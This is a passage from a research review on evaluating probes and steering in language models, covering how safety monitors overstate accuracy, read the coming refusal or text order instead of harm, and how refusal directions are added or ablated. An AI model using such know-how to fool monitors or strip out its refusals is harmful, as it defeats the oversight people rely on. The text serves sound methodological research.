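A researcher who tries many positions and reports the best one will tend to overstate how well it works. Suppose a search covers five template tokens in 32 layers, as in the search for a refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, and all 160 probes have a true AUROC of 0.80. On a test set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045. If the errors are independent, the best of the 160 probes will score about 0.92. Probes at neighbouring positions make similar errors, but even if the 160 behave like only ten independent probes, the best will score about 0.87.

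Choosing the position on separate data solves this, and random directions can show how much a search achieves by itself. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect whether a case violates a written rule, and put 200 random directions through the same search. The random directions reached an average AUROC of 0.714, so the probe's 0.952 is a smaller improvement than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

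The size of the bias depends on the data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes of truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths and reported the best of six directions at each. They had at least 1,000 held-out examples per concept, and choosing the direction on one half and testing it on the other changed the results little. Separate data mattered more for some of the Gemini probes, which can differ considerably between training runs. For one design, the error was 0.076 in the typical run and 0.045 in the run that did best on the validation data. Choosing the run that did best on the test data would have lowered the reported error to 0.022 without improving the monitor.

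Natarajan and colleagues found a similar gap. The training prompts that did best on validation data raised average AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best prompts for each test set after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. Not all of that gap is bias, since different kinds of deception may need different probes. The probe that ranked first on one half of a test set also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

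### Training at one position and scoring at another

Sadeghi and Becker measured this bias directly. They computed directions for truthfulness and sentiment from the last token of each text, then scored new texts in two ways. One used the last token again. The other scored every token and took the maximum:

| Concept | Model | AUROC at the last token | Change with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.051 |
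| Truthfulness | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.957 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.968 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | −0.054 |

The probe was not trained on tokens in the middle of a sentence, so its scores there may have a different average and a wider spread. Suppose it scores the last token 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but its scores for earlier tokens average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, regardless of truth. Among 30 such tokens, the highest score will typically be about 5 whether the statement is true or false, so the maximum over all tokens will mostly reflect noise.

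Sadeghi and Becker point out that their result is not evidence against scoring every token in general, because they did not train a direction on all of those tokens. When they averaged the states and recomputed the direction from the averages, the AUROC rose or fell by at most 0.016.

The Gemini study contains a similar mismatch. A probe trained with attention weights but scored with the maximum flagged 44% of benign long prompts, compared with 7.8% for one that used the maximum in both training and scoring. The mismatch is less clearly the cause here, because another probe without it flagged 82%.

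A mismatch between the tokens a probe is trained on and the tokens it scores can also create an apparent finding. One such case was the refusal-cliff probe, which was trained on the last thinking-end token and then used to score all of the thinking. By contrast, the probes on inserted assistant headers were trained and used on the same type of token.

### Reading the format or the coming refusal

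A probe at a fixed position can also learn something that usually accompanies the property it is meant to detect. At the final prompt token, the most likely candidate is the refusal the model is about to write.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and a probe detects only whether the model is about to refuse. As a harm detector, the probe will have an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.95. But it is useless as a monitor, because it misses every harmful request that the model answers, and those are the only requests for which a monitor is needed. Designers can avoid this by training and testing the probe on harmful requests that the model accepted, or by reading an earlier token, as Latent Guard does.

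The order of the text can matter just as much. Sadhu and colleagues probed the last token of a text that contained a rule and a case. Their probe's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case. The probe seems to have depended on the case coming last, where the last token's state may reflect how bad the case sounds.

Other tests support this reading. Deleting the rule left the AUROC at 0.955, even though the case then had no rule to violate. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.896, and a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914. The researchers then wrote sets of two rules and two cases in which neither the rule nor the case alone determined the answer. On these, the original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 in three models, and the best probe trained on the new data reached 0.670.

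Moving the probe to another token might not have helped. Separate classifiers that read the whole text also did little better than chance on these sets, while a language model that reasoned step by step got most of a smaller sample right. A probe can only read the relation between a rule and a case from the model's state if the model has worked it out by that token.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can check for these problems if a study of a probe or monitor does the following:

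- Print one complete example with its template tokens, marking which tokens the probe learned from and which it scores.
- State how the monitor combines scores, including the length of any window, and whether training used the same rule.
- List every position, layer and pooling rule that the researchers tried, and name the data that decided between them.
- Put random directions through the same search and report how well they do.
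- Give the share of harmful cases caught at the false-alarm rate intended for real use, as well as the AUROC.
- Set the threshold on whole conversations instead of single tokens, and report false alarms separately for short and long ones.
- For a monitor that runs while the model writes, report how much harmful text the user receives before it reacts.
- Report separate results for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.
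- Repeat the test with a different system message, a different final punctuation mark and the parts of the prompt in another order.
- Compare the probe with classifiers that use only word frequencies or the length of the text.

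## How the position of an intervention changes steering results

Steering changes the model's states, whereas a monitor only reads them. The researcher therefore chooses both which token to extract the steering vector from and which tokens to apply it to. The same vector can have very different effects depending on where the researcher applies it.

### One vector at many tokens

Suppose a researcher adds a vector *r* to the states in one layer, and an attention head then reads them. If the attention weights stay the same and we ignore normalisation, the head's output at position *i* changes by:

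change at *i* = (Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ) · *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ*r*

The sum runs over the steered positions that *i* can attend to. If the researcher steers every token, the weights add up to 1. If the researcher steers only the final prompt token, the sum at that token is its attention weight on itself. If that weight is 0.05, steering every token sends 20 times as much of the vector through this head.

The gap then grows because, under full steering, the states at every token also differ in the next layer, and later heads read those differences as well as the original vector. Full steering also adds *r* again at each new token of the answer. A single-token intervention can spread too, depending on its position. The causal mask prevents a vector added at the final prompt token from affecting earlier prompt tokens, but a vector added at the first token of the request can affect every position after it.

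In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added or subtracted a refusal vector at every prompt and answer token in three chat models, while holding one part of the computation at its unsteered values. Freezing the attention weights weakened steering by 8.8% on average, but freezing the value vectors weakened it by 64%. The refusal vector therefore works largely by changing what information attention heads move between tokens, and much less by changing where they attend.

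### What the standard refusal experiment can locate

Arditi and colleagues took each refusal direction from a single token position but added or removed it at every position. Their search therefore compares directions taken from different positions, but does not test how the results change when a direction is applied at different positions.

Ablating or adding a direction at every position can change refusal even if the direction came from a position the model doesn't use. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the model recognises harm at position A, copies the signal to B and C, and uses only the copy at B. If all the copies point the same way, a researcher could extract the direction from C. Ablating it everywhere would also remove the signal from A and B, so the model would stop refusing. Adding it everywhere to a harmless request would put the signal at B, so the model would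 refuse.

A different weakness of steering at a single token is that the vector may not resemble any activation the model normally has there. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen and a Llama model at the final prompt token. The tasks were changing verbs to the past tense and translating English into Spanish. Each prompt gave examples with shuffled answers, and the vector had to make the model do the task despite them.

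For comparison, the researchers took states from matching prompts with correct examples. The table shows how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 is the effect of replacing the final token's state in the chosen layer and all later ones:

| Intervention at the final prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
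| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

In Qwen, the full-strength vector was 77 times as long as the distance between the states for the correct and shuffled prompts. In Llama, it was 26 times as long. Restoring the model's own state at that token and layer had almost no effect, so the vector can't have worked just by restoring that state. The effect may have been small because later layers could still retrieve the shuffled examples from the rest of the prompt. These tasks are very different from refusal, but they show that steering can work where the model's own state has very little effect.

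Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to write down a running state through a series of moves, then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. This shows that later computation uses the edited value. The reply inversion task is meant to show the same for harmfulness.

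### How much steering each position can take

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, kept the extraction position fixed and varied where they applied the vector. They took every vector from the last prompt token and used it to steer answers to ordinary questions towards concepts such as C++ syntax. For each set of tokens, they set the maximum steering factor at the smallest multiple of the vector that corrupted most answers:

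| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These breaking points don't measure how well steering works at each position, but they show that comparing positions at equal strength would be misleading. A factor of 5 at every prompt token is enough to corrupt most answers, while at the last prompt token alone it is a tenth of the limit in Gemma and a sixteenth in Llama. If steering only the last token at that strength seemed to do nothing, the reason could be the low strength rather than the position.

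Steering up to 32 output tokens had the same limit as steering one prompt token, so the number of steered tokens doesn't explain the whole pattern. In both cases, most of the prompt's states stay intact, so the model can still use the question. Steering every prompt token changes those states, which may be why it is so disruptive. Output steering also has no effect on the first word of the answer, since the model predicts that word from the final prompt token. Because answers stopped at 32 tokens, the experiment could have missed a slower breakdown.

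#### Onset and stability

The limits show the strength at which the text breaks down, but not the strength at which the target concept first appears. Gao and colleagues divided each setting's range into 25 equal steps, so the same step is a different strength in each setting. Halfway through the range, the strength is 2.5 for all prompt tokens but 40 for Llama's last prompt token.

The steering strength at which a concept appears and the strength at which the text breaks down also tend to move together. In Gemma, shrinking the part of the vector perpendicular to the natural difference for each question raised both thresholds. A position that seems more stable may therefore just be receiving weaker steering.

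A fairer measure is the ratio between the factor at which the text breaks and the factor at which the concept appears. If the concept appears at a factor of 2 and the text breaks at 5, the ratio is 2.5. A setting where these factors are 20 and 50 has the same ratio, so it allows larger factors but gives no more room for steering.

### What steering one token achieves

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether steering has to continue throughout the answer. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers only one or five tokens, starting at the final prompt token. They compared it with steering throughout generation in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and politeness, and following two formats for mathematical answers.

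Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering provided, and it reduced accuracy less on knowledge or mathematics questions. However, full steering gave stronger control in some settings. For refusal in OLMo 3 7B, longer interventions added a little control but reduced accuracy more. In one example, the researchers steered only the final prompt token of a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model began with "Sorry" and completed the refusal without further steering.

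Refusal is well suited to steering at this token, because the model predicts the first word of its answer there. Qi and colleagues showed that a refusing opening is often enough to keep the rest of an answer safe. The formatting results are more surprising, because steering at the start changed how the model wrote its final answer after reasoning.

Zhu and Zhu do not settle how the effect lasts. Later tokens can attend to the altered states, but the first few words may also influence the rest of the answer. A researcher could separate these explanations by running the steered opening through the model again without the vector and letting the model continue. If the effect remained, the words alone would be enough to sustain it. A similar test by Yang, Meier and colleagues on a reasoning model suggests that the words can sustain at least part of the effect.

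In Zhu and Zhu's behavioural tests, steering always began at the final prompt token, so the tests compare how long steering lasted rather than where it started. They don't show whether steering a single token elsewhere, such as the last word of the request, would work as well.

#### Trading duration for strength

Zhu and Zhu also derived how strong single-token steering must be to replace weaker steering at many tokens. Writing *λ* for the strength at each of the many tokens and *β* for the strength at the single one:

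*β* = *λ* · (attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the single token)

If a head gives 40% of its attention to tokens steered at a strength of 0.1, and 2% to the single token, then *β*, the steering strength at the single token, is 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 2. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength from this formula came closest to reproducing the attention output of full steering.

The formula assumes that the vector barely changes the attention weights. Cheng and colleagues' results make this plausible for refusal, at least at ordinary steering strengths. But the ratio varies between heads and between the tokens that attend to the steered states, so no single *β* can match every head and token. Matching the attention output also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

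Another option is to train the vector for the tokens where it will act. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that intervene on only a few prompt tokens. These outperformed vectors applied to the full sequence on AxBench, a steering benchmark. This approach removes the mismatch between the tokens a vector is extracted from and the tokens it is applied to, but a vector optimised to work at a token may not resemble anything the model computes there.

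### Letting the strength vary between tokens

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how the effect of a written instruction varies across an answer. They ran a model on the same sycophantic answer with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, then subtracted one run's internal states from the other's at each token. The difference was large at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries and points where the answer could have continued differently, and very small at others. Ordinary steering instead adds the same amount at every token.

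They therefore trained a method that sets the strength at each token from the token's own state:

*x*′ = *x* + *α* · max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*) · *z*

Here *z* is the steering direction, *α* is the overall strength, and *w* and *b* determine how much each token receives. Where *w* · *x* + *b* is negative, the method adds nothing. The table shows how strongly answers expressed three undesirable traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) when the researchers tuned every method to the same level of coherence:

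| Model | One layer, constant strength | One layer, varying strength | All layers, constant strength | All layers, varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

Varying the steering strength helped considerably when the researchers steered one layer. When they steered all layers, scores were already close to 100, which left little room for improvement. Under a stricter coherence requirement, the all-layer scores were lower, and varying the strength gave mixed results.

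The gain was larger for format instructions. Across four models, single-layer steering raised the share of answers that followed the instruction from 11–19% to 55–66%. Written instructions still did better in three of the four.

Constant steering adds the same vector at every token, but later layers can make its effect strong at some tokens and weak at others. In the steered layer, it made the states less similar to those produced by prompting than they were without steering. In later layers, the states became more similar to the prompted ones, and the pattern across tokens also began to resemble prompting.

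### Different directions that act like one control

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that steering succeeds with many different directions, which makes success with any one of them weaker evidence about position. They computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't perform. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

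The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, selected so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B raised refusals to at least 92% for both groups. Most directions had similar effects in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The main exception was the direction from incomplete questions, which raised refusals to only 65% to 70% in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

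Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control on whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in the kind of refusal they produce. For example, a direction derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced warnings about harm.

The high steering strengths exaggerate the similarity, because directions can't differ much in refusal rate once the model refuses nearly everything. The researchers report the same general trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts with weaker steering, although directions from refusals unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

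Ablating the directions revealed larger differences. Ablating one of them stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals in Qwen, depending on the direction, and at most 14.1% in Gemma. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen and 81.1% in Gemma.

#### Why adding can hide what removing reveals

Suppose a model's later layers produce a refusal whenever the first number in a state is above 1. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular and have length 1. Adding either one to a harmless state of (0, 0) at a strength of 10 raises the first number to 7.1, so the model refuses.

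Suppose a harmful request produces the state (4, 0). Ablating the first direction gives (2, −2), and ablating the second gives (2, 2). The first number is still above 1 in both cases, so the model still refuses. Each direction overlaps enough with the real signal to cause a refusal when added at high strength, but ablating either one leaves enough of that signal for the model to refuse.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They obtained refusal vectors by three methods, with pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the connections between attention heads and MLPs that carried the vectors' effects overlapped by roughly 90%, and the connections identified for one vector also carried most of another's effect. The analysis adds up each connection's importance over all tokens, so it shows which components are involved but not at which positions.

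#### From a direction to a position

If many directions can steer a model in the same way, the success of one is weak evidence about the role of the token it came from. The best extraction position also depends on the intervention. In Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues used a direction from the second-to-last prompt token at layer 16 to cause refusals, and one from the end-of-turn marker at layer 12 to prevent them. If the best extraction position were simply where the model decides to refuse, it should be the same for both interventions.

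### A fair design

To learn about position, a researcher could extract directions from the last instruction token, the end-of-turn marker and the final prompt token, then apply each direction at each of those tokens alone. With the layer fixed, this gives nine combinations. The pattern of results would be more informative than any single success:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every direction works at one application token and fails at the others | later layers respond to the signal mainly at that token |
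| One direction works at every application token and the others fail | its extraction token gives a cleaner direction |
| Each direction works only at the token it came from | the model represents the signal differently at different tokens |
| Every combination works | the steering is too strong, or several tokens can trigger the behaviour |

The experiment should be repeated in several layers, since a token may matter in one layer but not another. Applying each direction at all prompt tokens, all answer tokens and the whole sequence would then show how much intervening on more tokens adds to the steering effect.

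Steering vectors of equal length aren't necessarily equally strong at different tokens. Researchers can compare tokens more fairly by measuring strength relative to the natural difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at the steered token, so that a strength of 1 is a change of ordinary size there. They can increase the strength until the output becomes incoherent, and compare settings at the strength where each makes the model refuse, say, half of a set of harmless requests. A token that reaches this point at a strength of 1 is a better candidate for one the model normally uses than a token that needs 50. Applying random vectors of the same length at the same token shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the change.

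The comparison should also cover the settings' side effects at that point, including accuracy on unrelated questions and coherence in answers much longer than 32 tokens. For ablation, the equivalent is to compare settings that prevent the same share of refusals. Blocking the answer tokens from attending to the steered token would show how much of the effect depends on direct attention to its altered state.
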